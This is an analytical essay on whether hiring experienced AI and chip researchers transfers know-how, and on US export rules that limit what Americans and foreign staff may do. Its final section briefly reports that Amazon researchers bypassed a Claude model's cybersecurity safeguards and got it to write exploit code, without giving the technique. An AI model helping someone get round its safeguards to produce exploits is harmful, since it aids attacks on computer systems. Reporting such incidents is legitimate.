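ByteDance's own claims about its models don't show a sudden jump after Wu arrived. In January 2025 it said that Doubao 1.5 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on several tests, and in February 2026 it said that Doubao 2.0 matched GPT-5.2. In December 2026 Zhu, who now reports to Wu, admitted that a fairly clear gap to OpenAI and Anthropic remained, according to *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026). Keeping up with fast-moving rivals is still an achievement, and ByteDance might have slipped back without Wu. But it was also spending far more, and its managers were considering $100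 billion of capital spending for 2027, four times the 2025 figure.

Wu's most visible contribution has been to reorganise Seed's model development, which he had split into five departments by October 2026, including one for pretraining data and one for reinforcement learning. *字节Seed大重组*, a commentary on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), credits him with bringing over Google DeepMind's way of running a laboratory and argues that no individual departure can now stop model development. If that is right, Wu brought something like Collins's collective knowledge, and it took about eighteen months to put most of the new structure in place. The commentary doesn't measure whether the models improved as a result.

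Wu's experience would also have been less useful without chips. Zhu cited industry estimates that the leading American laboratories pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them written by AI models. He estimated that producing 100 trillion usable tokens of this kind might take as much computing as generating 1,000 trillion. Someone who had learned at Google how to make such data couldn't do much with that skill with less computing power.

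### Yao Shunyu at Tencent

Yao Shunyu worked on AI agents at OpenAI before moving to Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat. Tencent named him chief AI scientist on 17 December 2025, according to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). He also took charge of two new departments, one for AI infrastructure and one for language models.

Tencent's models then improved quickly. In February 2026 the company began rebuilding the software it used for pretraining and reinforcement learning. In April it released Hy3 preview, a model with 295 billion weights that Tencent (2026) called the most intelligent in the series so far. Hy4 Preview, with 770 billion weights, followed in August, and the finished Hy4 came out in November.

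Hy4's quality is harder to judge. In a blind test, 213 finance professionals gave it the highest score, 3.04, ahead of 2.97 for one of DeepSeek's models and 2.68 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Tencent ran the test with its financial technology business, after training Hy4 on tens of thousands of real work tasks, many of them financial. Reviewers at a Chinese technology outlet liked the August version but thought it still fell short of the best models (爱范儿's *实测混元Hy4 Preview* (2026)). In November Yao's team said that post-training had the most room for improvement and that overlong reasoning was the model's hardest behaviour to fix, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*.

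Yao had many experienced colleagues. About 70 technical employees left ByteDance's Seed in the year to April 2026, and nearly 30 of them went to Tencent to work on AI infrastructure and data systems, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance's Seed team loses 70 staff*. In March, TechNode (2026) listed training infrastructure and reinforcement learning, both of which Tencent was rebuilding, among the specialities Tencent was hiring from Seed. A second former OpenAI researcher, Yonglong Tian, joined in July and now leads Tencent's work on multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text.

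Computing power is another possible explanation. Just before Hy4 Preview came out, Dowson Tong, a senior Tencent executive, said that a serious company-wide shortage had slowed model training. A model with more than twice as many weights as its predecessor would probably have been better even if Yao had stayed at OpenAI. The speed of the rebuild suggests that experienced recruits helped, but the credit belongs to several dozen people, most of whom came from another Chinese company.

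### Meta, which already had the chips

Meta's hiring in 2025 is a better test, because Meta was not short of money or computing power and spent about $72 billion on capital projects that year. The Llama 4 models it released in April disappointed many developers. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million.

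The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave it 52 on its general index, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. The best models from the three rivals scored higher. Meta said its new methods could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power.

Meta reported that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen to below 10 per cent of what it had been, which is more than a year of ordinary progress would explain. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this requirement halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall to 2^(−12/8), or about 35 per cent, after twelve months.

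Some of the difference may come from Meta's inefficient starting point, since a laboratory that is behind can catch up by adopting published methods. Maverick was also not a reasoning model, and by 2026 the methods for training one were widely known. But Meta already had enough chips and access to published papers in 2025, so its case is the strongest evidence here that recruits can supply something a rich company is missing. It took a large group of recruits about nine months, and several of the first left within weeks of joining.

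### Liang Mong-song and the chip industry

The best-documented case comes from chipmaking. Liang Mong-song was a senior research director at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He left in February 2009, taught at a South Korean university with close links to Samsung, and formally joined Samsung in July 2011.

Samsung was then behind TSMC. In early 2015 it began mass production of 14-nanometre chips, some months before TSMC began volume production with its comparable 16-nanometre process. (The numbers are names for generations of technology, and smaller ones are newer.) TSMC had sued Liang and given the court an expert comparison, which found that Samsung's chips had become steadily more like TSMC's over several generations. In August 2015, when Samsung was already selling the 14-nanometre chips, Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order barring Liang from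 working for Samsung until the end of that year.

In October 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which was struggling with 28-nanometre production. SMIC was making 14-nanometre chips by the end of 2019. In a resignation letter that became public in December 2020, Liang wrote that his team had developed five generations of technology, from 28 to 7 nanometres, in about three years, and that other companies would need ten years or more. He was in a dispute with the board, so he had reason to stress his role. But in 2022 outside engineers took apart a chip on sale and concluded that SMIC had made it with a 7-nanometre process.

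Samsung and SMIC both sped up after hiring Liang, which is harder to attribute to coincidence than a single case would be. But neither company depended on him alone. Samsung had huge budgets and years of joint research with IBM, and Liang wrote in his letter that his SMIC team had more than 2,000 engineers. SMIC also couldn't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, and Liang's experience couldn't replace them.

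### How many researchers leave the United States

In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that headhunters had moved more than 30 US-based AI researchers to China in a year, up from low single digits before. Recruiters know only about their own placements, so the figure leaves out people who returned to China without a recruiter and those who moved from China to the US. Recruiters also benefit from the impression that many researchers are moving.

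Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 researchers who had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. The group came from a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were in other countries.

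The sample has only 100 people, so the true rate of departure to China could plausibly be from about 5 to 17 per cent. It is also limited to people who had already settled in the United States by 2019 and published academic papers, so it doesn't cover younger researchers or engineers who never publish. The two researchers found signs that fewer Chinese researchers were coming to the United States.

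Even a low departure rate can matter a great deal if the right person leaves. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023 after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Another founded a start-up, two took leading posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at some of China's top universities.

### DeepSeek's home-grown staff

DeepSeek looks like a counterexample to the idea that know-how has to arrive from abroad. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers and their authors' institutions, to trace the careers of researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026.

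| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

In the first study, 31 of the 49 authors with an American affiliation had it for only one year. By these figures, most of the people who built DeepSeek's models never worked or studied abroad, and few of the rest stayed long.

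The figures are rough because the author lists include staff who labelled data or worked on business and compliance. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 47 such people among its 197 authors. They are probably less likely to have worked abroad, so a count of engineers alone might show more international experience. Among the 31 people named on every paper, half of those with known affiliations had spent time outside China.

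Mistakes in matching names probably have the opposite effect. The American institutions in the first study include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre and a fuel-cell company, which suggests that the catalogue sometimes merged a DeepSeek engineer's record with a namesake's. It lists several moves between China and the United States for Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, although published accounts say he spent his career in Hangzhou. The catalogue also misses anyone who studied or worked abroad without publishing.

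The update adds that 70.3 per cent of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China. This figure isn't directly comparable with Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that 87 per cent stayed in the United States, because the two studies selected their subjects differently. Anyone who wrote a DeepSeek paper very likely works for a Chinese company, so a sample of DeepSeek authors doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers go home.

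Even with these errors, it seems safe to conclude that a frontier-class laboratory doesn't need many people from American companies. DeepSeek's engineers could learn from published work, from the minority of colleagues with foreign experience and, above all, from training one model after another. This is evidence against the idea that only an existing frontier developer can pass on the skill. The skill may still be important, because DeepSeek's core group had ample opportunity to develop its own while working together on seven papers in a little over two years.

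### How many people have to move

Training a frontier model involves too many specialities for one person to know them all, whereas a laser builder could learn enough from one good visit. DeepSeek credited about 150 people with research and engineering on V3. The more than twenty British scientists who came home from Los Alamos did not, between them, know how to make every part of the bomb.

A much smaller group can be enough to start. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in April 2023, and that September the company released a model with 7 billion weights that beat a Meta Llama 2 model nearly twice its size. Two of the founders had worked on the original LLaMA, so they had recently done almost the same job. They also hired more engineers and raised over $100 million before the release. Their model was far smaller than frontier models of the time, and the number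 of specialists needed has surely grown since.

A recruit's contribution also depends on the new employer's existing staff. A company like ByteDance has teams that can act on a newcomer's advice at once, so one person who knows which approach works could save it months. A firm with chips but no laboratory would need people who between them had experience with data, large training runs, reinforcement learning and testing. Judging by Mistral and Tencent, perhaps ten to thirty people would be enough, though neither case fits exactly. A criminal group that only wants to run a stolen model may not need anyone from a frontier developer.

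Researchers who change employers can't use all of their skills in the new job. Google engineers, for example, are used to Google's own chips and internal software. Seed pretrained an open-weight model on Chinese chips in 2025, and someone arriving from Google would have had to learn about those chips from the people already there.

### How quickly know-how goes stale

The details a researcher remembers lose value as methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a training recipe unchanged since the researcher left would need about 2.8 times as much computing as a current one after a year, and 8 times as much after two. This overstates the loss if the new employer also follows published research, as any serious laboratory would.

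Some kinds of knowledge stay useful longer than others. The right value for a setting may be useless after the next change of architecture, and a rival may rediscover it anyway, as the DAPO team did within about two months of DeepSeek's paper. Knowing how to judge whether a small experiment will work at full scale probably stays useful for years. Wu's 17 years of experience at Google would have been valuable even if he remembered none of the numbers in Gemini's configuration files. Chip know-how seems to last even longer. Liang was still very useful to Samsung when he formally started there more than two years after leaving TSMC.

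Because know-how ages quickly, a company that hires its way to the front has to keep recruiting or learn to produce new know-how itself to stay there. Zhu gave this as a reason for Seed's decision not to distil rivals' models. Adding trillions of tokens of copied data would quickly improve a model, he said, but the team wouldn't know how the data was made and could no longer tell whether its own pretraining work was any good. ByteDance has an interest in saying that it doesn't copy, but the argument is sound.

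Researchers can also move again and take their know-how with them. Qiao Siyuan left Google for ByteDance soon after Wu did, then left for Meta before the end of 2025, according to TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance's Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025). Meta could therefore benefit from what he learned at both Google and ByteDance.

### What keeps people where they are

California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce non-compete clauses, which bar an employee from joining a rival. Most other states enforce them to some degree, and a court struck down a federal ban in 2024. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some staff to stay out of the industry for six months or a year. If know-how goes out of date as quickly as Epoch AI's estimate implies, a year's wait makes much of what a recruit knows obsolete, but the recruit's judgement remains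 useful.

American companies can also sue over trade secrets. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI, and a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. These cases are much easier to bring when someone has taken files. The law also protects memorised secrets, but it lets employees keep their general skill and experience, which include most tacit know-how.

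Chinese law allows non-compete agreements of up to two years for senior and technical staff. Nearly 30 people still moved from ByteDance's Seed team to Tencent, so either many had no such agreement or ByteDance didn't enforce it.

The Chinese authorities have more direct means. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that they had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had stopped two founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta had agreed to buy, from leaving the country. Such limits make it harder for American companies to recruit Chinese staff and for those staff to learn from foreign colleagues in person.

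American visa policy affects who comes and who feels able to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang note that Chinese researchers have faced long visa renewal delays since 2018, which left some unsure whether they could finish their degrees. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told a reporter, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too" (Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*). Export controls separately limit what some foreign employees may see and what Americans may do for companies abroad.

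### Keeping foreign researchers or keeping them out

The United States would lose a lot of AI talent if it admitted fewer foreign researchers to keep know-how from leaving with them. In 2022, 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to a Paulson Institute study that Nikkei Asia cites. Sheehan estimates that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American AI research, and finds it hard to imagine that theft could take away as much as they contribute.

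His comparison leaves out the skills that researchers legally take with them when they go home, which may transfer more than theft does. It also measures research only in total, but a government may care more about whether a particular rival catches up in a particular year. If one returning researcher in a hundred founds a company like Moonshot, the loss could be serious even though nearly all the others stay.

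But shutting researchers out wouldn't prevent that loss. Judging by DeepSeek's staff, China can probably train most of the people it needs, and someone refused an American visa is likely to take a job at a Chinese laboratory instead. Driving out people who have already learned the work is worse. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US government accused him of communist sympathies and withdrew his security clearance. It then kept him from leaving the country until 1955, by many accounts so that his knowledge would go out of date. He moved to China that year and later led its missile programme.

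## The 2022 US limits on Americans helping Chinese chip plants

In October 2022 the US government began requiring Americans to get a licence before giving certain kinds of help to China's advanced chip plants, even if they lived in China and worked for a Chinese company. The government said it would normally refuse these licences. This went further than visa rules and non-compete agreements, which influence where an expert works.

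The limits were part of a larger package from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs most US export controls. The package also restricted sales to China of AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips. Kendler (2022) explained in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the United States now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The bureau announced the package on 7 October, and the limits on people took effect on 12 October.

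### Who needs a licence, and for what

The limits are in section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations, which applies to "US persons". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023), these are US citizens, permanent residents and protected people such as refugees, wherever they live, along with companies organised under US law and anyone in the United States. A Chinese engineer on a work visa in California is therefore a US person only while she is in the country.

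Section 744.6 already barred Americans from knowingly supporting foreign weapons programmes and Chinese military intelligence, although Fortune (2022) called the 2022 limits the first export controls on China to cover people as well as organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it hard for anyone to know whether they were giving such support. It therefore gave public notice that work on the most advanced chips could contribute to weapons, and that Americans needed a licence even when they couldn't tell how the chips would be used.

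The original rule applied to plants in China that made any of these:

- logic chips (processors) with three-dimensional transistors, or at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below;
- NAND flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, with 128 or more layers;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below.

Americans needed a licence to supply a plant with specialised production equipment, materials, software or technology even if they didn't know what the plant made. For some of the most advanced tools, they needed one whatever the plant made.

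The chip-plant limits cover fewer kinds of help than the older limits on weapons and military intelligence. Those older limits matter again for AI. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the government's online copy of this section of the regulations, contains both sets of limits as they stood in August 2026.

| | Weapons and military intelligence | Advanced chip plants |
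|---|---|---|
| Help that needs a licence | Supplying items, or any contract, service or job that may assist | Authorising or making deliveries; installing, maintaining or repairing equipment |
| What the American must know | That the help may assist one of these uses | Usually that the item is for a covered plant |
| Licence policy | Refusal if the help would contribute materially to weapons; presumption of refusal for military intelligence | Presumption of refusal for Chinese companies, with some exceptions |

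### Reaching a machine with no American parts

Ordinary export controls let the US government restrict American machines, and often foreign machines that contain American parts or depend on American technology. A Japanese machine with neither would fall outside those controls, but under section 744.6 an American would still need a licence to install or repair it in an advanced Chinese plant.

This matters because equipment suppliers typically keep staff on site to help run their chipmaking machines, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) mentions. Those engineers have seen the same machine working, or failing, in other plants. They resemble the visitors from working laboratories who passed on the know-how for building the TEA laser.

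It is less clear whether the rule covers an American's advice. The regulations count technology as an item, including information that someone passes on by word of mouth. An American who described a Japanese company's unpublished process to engineers at a covered plant could therefore be transferring an item. But the chip-plant limits do not list advice as such, and they exclude published information, the results of fundamental research, and activities with no direct connection to supplying or servicing specific items.

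An experienced manager might listen to three plans for a new production line and say which one will fail. Her judgement could save the plant a year, but she may not have transferred any technology that a lawyer could identify. The text therefore covers the most tacit know-how least well. But if she had learned a controlled process in the United States, passing it on to Chinese nationals could require a licence under other export rules.

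### Later changes

In November 2023 the bureau exempted Americans who worked for companies headquartered in the United States or allied countries, unless a Chinese company owned most of the employer. It didn't want to discourage allied companies from hiring Americans. It also excluded assembly, testing and packaging from the limits, because they don't change how advanced a chip is.

Other changes extended the rule beyond China and Macau to a group of countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia, Belarus and Venezuela, and explicitly listed installation as a kind of servicing. By August 2026, the limits on supplying and servicing plants applied only if the owner or its ultimate parent was headquartered in one of these places, so they no longer covered, for example, a South Korean company's factory in China.

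The bureau also clarified who within a company needs a licence. Clerical staff who carry out somebody else's decision don't, but an executive who approves a restricted delivery does. Executives can't avoid the requirement by arranging not to hear about such deliveries, because the bureau would consider what they should have known. An American at a company that does some restricted work can comply by taking no part in that work.

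### Companies pulled people out within days

American engineers from KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron began leaving Chinese plants the weekend after the announcement, before the limits on people took effect, according to a Taiwanese report relayed by Asia Times. Tokyo Electron is Japanese, so the rule also affected Americans at a foreign supplier. ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, told its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers. KLA and Lam temporarily cut off contact with Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory (RSIS, 2022).

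Chinese companies acted just as quickly. The equipment maker Naura told its American staff to stop work. YMTC asked Americans in core technical posts to leave, according to Fox Business' *Chinese chip maker fires all American workers*. A senior engineer quoted in Jeong's *US Export Controls Leave No Choice* said some of them had been key to the company's breakthroughs in flash memory. YMTC's chief executive, Simon Yang, who held an American passport, had stepped down shortly before the announcement.

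The total number of people who left isn't known. Fortune cited an estimate that the rule could affect hundreds of Americans in China's chip industry. Evertiq reported that 16 listed Chinese chip companies had 43 American top executives between them. Many were born in China, trained in the United States and later went back.

Most of these companies did more than the rules required, since an American engineer could legally have stayed at YMTC while avoiding the restricted activities. But asking the engineer to resign was safer for both, because the company would otherwise have had to decide in each meeting what counted as transferring technology, and the engineer faced penalties if it decided wrongly. The bureau seems to have expected few people to seek permission. It estimated that the main chip-plant provision would lead to only five licence applications a year, out of about 1,700 for the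 whole package.

Some people kept their jobs, including Gerald Yin, a naturalised US citizen who founded the equipment maker AMEC in Shanghai in 2004. Soon after the rule came out, AMEC said its business was "operating as normal" (South China Morning Post, *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business is 'operating as normal'*). Two of its American directors later left the board, but Yin kept running the company. AMEC's earlier annual reports had listed him as American, but its 2024 report listed him as a Chinese citizen. Once someone in his position gives up US citizenship, section 744.6 no longer applies to what he does in China.

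### Did Chinese chip production suffer?

YMTC kept catching up, at least technically, although TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory’s Efforts at Tech Catch Up* had suggested in November 2022 that its attempt might fail. By early 2025 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to see how they work, had found YMTC memory with about 270 layers, more than twice the rule's threshold, and 16-nanometre DRAM from another Chinese company, CXMT.

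Chinese logic chips advanced too. SMIC had made a 7-nanometre chip before the rule, and in August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor. In December 2025 TechInsights identified a newer SMIC process that packed transistors more densely, though less densely than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Chinese companies had made progress on all three types of chip that the rule was meant to hold back.

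The Chinese chipmakers might have moved faster with their American staff. It is also hard to tell from the chips TechInsights examined how many the companies could make or what share were faulty, and experienced process engineers probably make the most difference to both. As late as November 2026, Moonshot expected its releases to slow sharply if it lost access to American chips abroad, so Chinese factories were evidently not yet making enough good AI chips to replace them.

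It is very hard to say how much of that shortage is due to the loss of people. The same package stopped American companies from sending equipment and spare parts to these plants, so a Lam engineer would often have had little to install even if she had been free to go. In December 2022 the United States also put YMTC on its Entity List, which restricted the company's purchases further. Memory prices were collapsing too, which hurt every producer. The lithography machines SMIC can't buy are an obvious explanation for why it is behind TSMC.

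After the November 2023 exemption, section 744.6 no longer stopped Americans at Tokyo Electron and ASML from returning to Chinese plants. If the lack of their skills had been holding production back, output should have improved soon afterwards. But Japan and the Netherlands had introduced their own equipment controls a few months earlier, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

AMEC's results are just as ambiguous. Its revenue nearly doubled from 4.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 9.1 billion in 2024, despite the departures from its board. Chinese plants that could no longer buy American machines had a strong reason to buy AMEC's, so the equipment ban may have helped the company more than the limits on Americans hurt it.

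The evidence shows at most that the limits on people caused sudden disruption and deprived some firms of valuable staff. There is no sign that they stopped any major line of development. Chinese companies had employed many of these Americans for years, long enough for them to train colleagues who could stay. A rule like this can only prevent further teaching, because colleagues keep what they have already learned.

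### When helping to train an AI model needs a licence

The government has not applied the chip-plant approach to AI laboratories, but the older part of section 744.6 covers some AI work. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explained when. An American may need a licence for any support, contract, service or employment that may assist the training of an AI model if two conditions hold:

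- the training is for a party with headquarters in China, Macau or another country in the arms-embargo group;
- the American has "knowledge" that the model will serve a military-intelligence use or a use connected with weapons of mass destruction.

An American engineer might join a company in Beijing to keep its training runs stable. The statement doesn't require her to get a licence if the model is a general chatbot and nothing points to a forbidden use. But she needs one if she learns that a military-intelligence agency has ordered the model, even if the company trains it entirely on Chinese chips.

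Cases in between are harder. If the company has worked for such an agency before, she would have to judge how likely it is that the new model will go there too. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* points out, and she can't avoid having it by refusing to ask. Lawyers have advised caution. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) notes that the statement is not a regulation, but that publishing it can give companies the knowledge that triggers a licence requirement. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* interprets the test as whether the help "may" serve a forbidden use, which is broader than the statement's "will".

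The limits in Section 744.6 cover work for Chinese military intelligence, but not for the rest of the armed forces unless the work involves weapons of mass destruction or missiles. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* proposed extending the limits to military users, military production and intelligence agencies more generally. The August 2026 text does not include that change.

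That text also contains no special limit on working for a foreign AI laboratory. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes new rules and reversals on chips, but nothing that would treat AI laboratories the way the 2022 rule treated chip plants. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres is also about chips.

Some members of Congress have proposed going further. The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 House bill that lapsed, would have given the bureau explicit power to control Americans' activities involving AI systems that threaten national security. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would bar Americans from AI research and development in China or with certain Chinese organisations, but it has not become law.

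Without such a law, the bureau could try the argument it used for chips and give notice that training any frontier model might contribute to weapons. It would then not need to show that a particular American knew of a forbidden use. The 2025 statement partly does this by saying that access to advanced chips for training could enable such uses. But people also use general models to write emails and teach mathematics, so the connection with weapons would be easier to challenge than it was for a list of chip plants.

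### The case for extending the rule to AI laboratories

Supporters of an extension can point to the researchers whom headhunters have recruited to China, and to Meta's recovery as a sign of how valuable experienced recruits can be. Stolen files and copied model outputs leave out some of what these people know, and controls on chips or weights would not stop an American from explaining it in person in China.

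Companies also responded to the 2022 rule within days, removing people without waiting for a court case, and the rule cost the government little to run. An AI version would probably have a similar effect on Americans with families, pensions or property in the United States, who have a lot to lose by breaking the law. It would cover paid consultants as well as employees, and neither would have to guess what a Chinese company meant to do with its model.

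People often use Liang Mong-song's career as the model for this argument, but the US limits would have covered him only if he was a US person.

### Why AI would be harder

The rule's biggest weakness would be the people it leaves out. A Chinese citizen who returns home from an American laboratory stops being a US person on arrival unless she is still a permanent resident, a status she can give up. More than half of the DeepSeek authors with known affiliations had only ever worked at Chinese institutions. British, Canadian and French researchers could also keep working for Chinese laboratories, because the rule would not apply to them outside the United States. One commenter on the 2022 rule objected that no ally had imposed similar limits on its own citizens. The bureau responded by loosening the rule for Americans at allied companies, but this did not restrict anyone else.

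AI skill is also less concentrated than chip-making skill. A chip plant may depend on a few people who have brought the same kind of process into production before, and they could have learned to do it at only a limited number of advanced plants. Thousands of people have now trained large models, including at Meituan, a food-delivery company. Much of what they know is in published papers, which the chip-plant rule exempts and an AI rule presumably would exempt too. Chip know-how seems to stay useful for longer, so keeping one expert away from a chip plant probably causes a longer delay than keeping one away from an AI laboratory.

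Enforcing the rule would require investigators to judge conversations. They can find out whether an engineer entered a building and serviced a particular machine there. The major cases that Miller & Chevalier highlight all concern companies that supplied equipment, software or other products, which leave invoices and shipping records. Useful help with an AI model could be one sentence in a video call, such as a suggestion to go back another 3,500 steps when a training run keeps failing. To decide whether that was illegal, an investigator would need to know what the American said, whether it had already been published in a paper, and how capable the model was going to be.

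A similar rule for AI would also need a threshold. The 2022 thresholds were physical features that an outsider could check by cutting open a chip. An AI threshold might use the amount of computing in a training run, but the helper may not know that figure, and a modest run can test a method meant for a much larger one. Without a threshold, the rule could cover an American student who helped a friend in Beijing fine-tune a small open-weight model.

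Some researchers would respond by choosing China over the United States. Yin seems to have done so late in a career that the United States had helped make possible. Younger researchers could decide before applying for a green card, and foreign laboratories might avoid hiring Americans, as the bureau feared allied chip companies would. Because American AI research depends so heavily on Chinese researchers, the United States could lose more know-how from even a small shift than the rule kept at home. The size of that shift is uncertain, because the rule would affect only people who wanted to work for Chinese laboratories while keeping their ties to America.

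A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. It could require a licence only for paid work at named laboratories, so that investigators could check contracts and payments without reconstructing technical conversations. It would miss informal advice and do little against China's strongest companies, which already have people who can train others.

Such a rule would most hinder a state that had money and chips but had to hire nearly all its expertise. Some of the most likely examples, such as the United Arab Emirates, are outside the arms-embargo group, and the United States wants to sell them its AI. In July 2026 the bureau made its export rules more favourable to the Emirates. A ban on Americans working there would conflict with that policy, and a ban on Americans working in China would target the country that needs them least.

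## The June 2026 US licence order on Anthropic's models

The 2022 limits stop covering most foreign researchers once they leave the United States, but an older part of the export rules covers them while they are there. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country. In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended this idea to AI models, ordering Anthropic not to give any foreigner, including its own foreign staff, access to its two newest models without a licence.

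### When teaching counts as an export

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a US permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The regulation, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in China who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. The rule doesn't cover engineers with US green cards.

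"Technology" here means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, a guide for its researchers, lists conversations, demonstrations, visual inspection and practical instruction among the ways to release it. If Collins's TEA laser had been a controlled American technology, showing a British visitor the frame that held the capacitor could have required a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, so a brief look doesn't necessarily count.

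The rules exclude published information and the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and share. The research exclusion doesn't cover everything in a university laboratory. For instance, a university may need a licence to show a foreign student secret technology that a company has lent to a project.

Most know-how about training AI models has fallen outside the deemed-export rule. Much of it is in published papers, which the rule excludes. A laboratory's secret methods aren't excluded, but a company needs a licence only for technology that the rules control, and the control list has had no entry for methods of training general-purpose models. An engineer in San Francisco ordinarily didn't need a licence to explain to a Chinese colleague how to rescue a failing training run.

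Officials left some of this leeway deliberately. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that the Biden administration exempted most of its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on American business.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) added some model weights to the export control list as entry 4E091. The rule also restricted AI chips. The new entry covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless the developer had published them.

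A common estimate of training operations is 6 × weights used per token × training tokens. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights per token, so a closed model of the same design would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 160 trillion tokens (10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11)). ByteDance's Zhu Wenjia cited estimates that the leading American laboratories pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, so the entry would probably cover their largest current models. It would not cover K3, because anyone may download its weights.

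A company would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to any other country. An exception applied to companies headquartered in a listed group of countries, mostly close allies, if they kept the weights in a facility that met certain security requirements. The bureau would normally have refused licences for China. The rule also covered weights that a company produced abroad with controlled chips, and a company could not have avoided it by fine-tuning or compressing the weights.

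The entry covered model weights but not the methods that produced them, so a laboratory could still have taught those methods to foreign staff. Companies never had to comply, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, the bureau, by then under President Trump, announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Miller & Chevalier explain that the bureau stopped enforcing the rule but left the text in the regulations.

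### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two shared one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked a wide range of cybersecurity tasks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

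At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement included deemed exports, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that officials had described the suspected bypass to the company only verbally.

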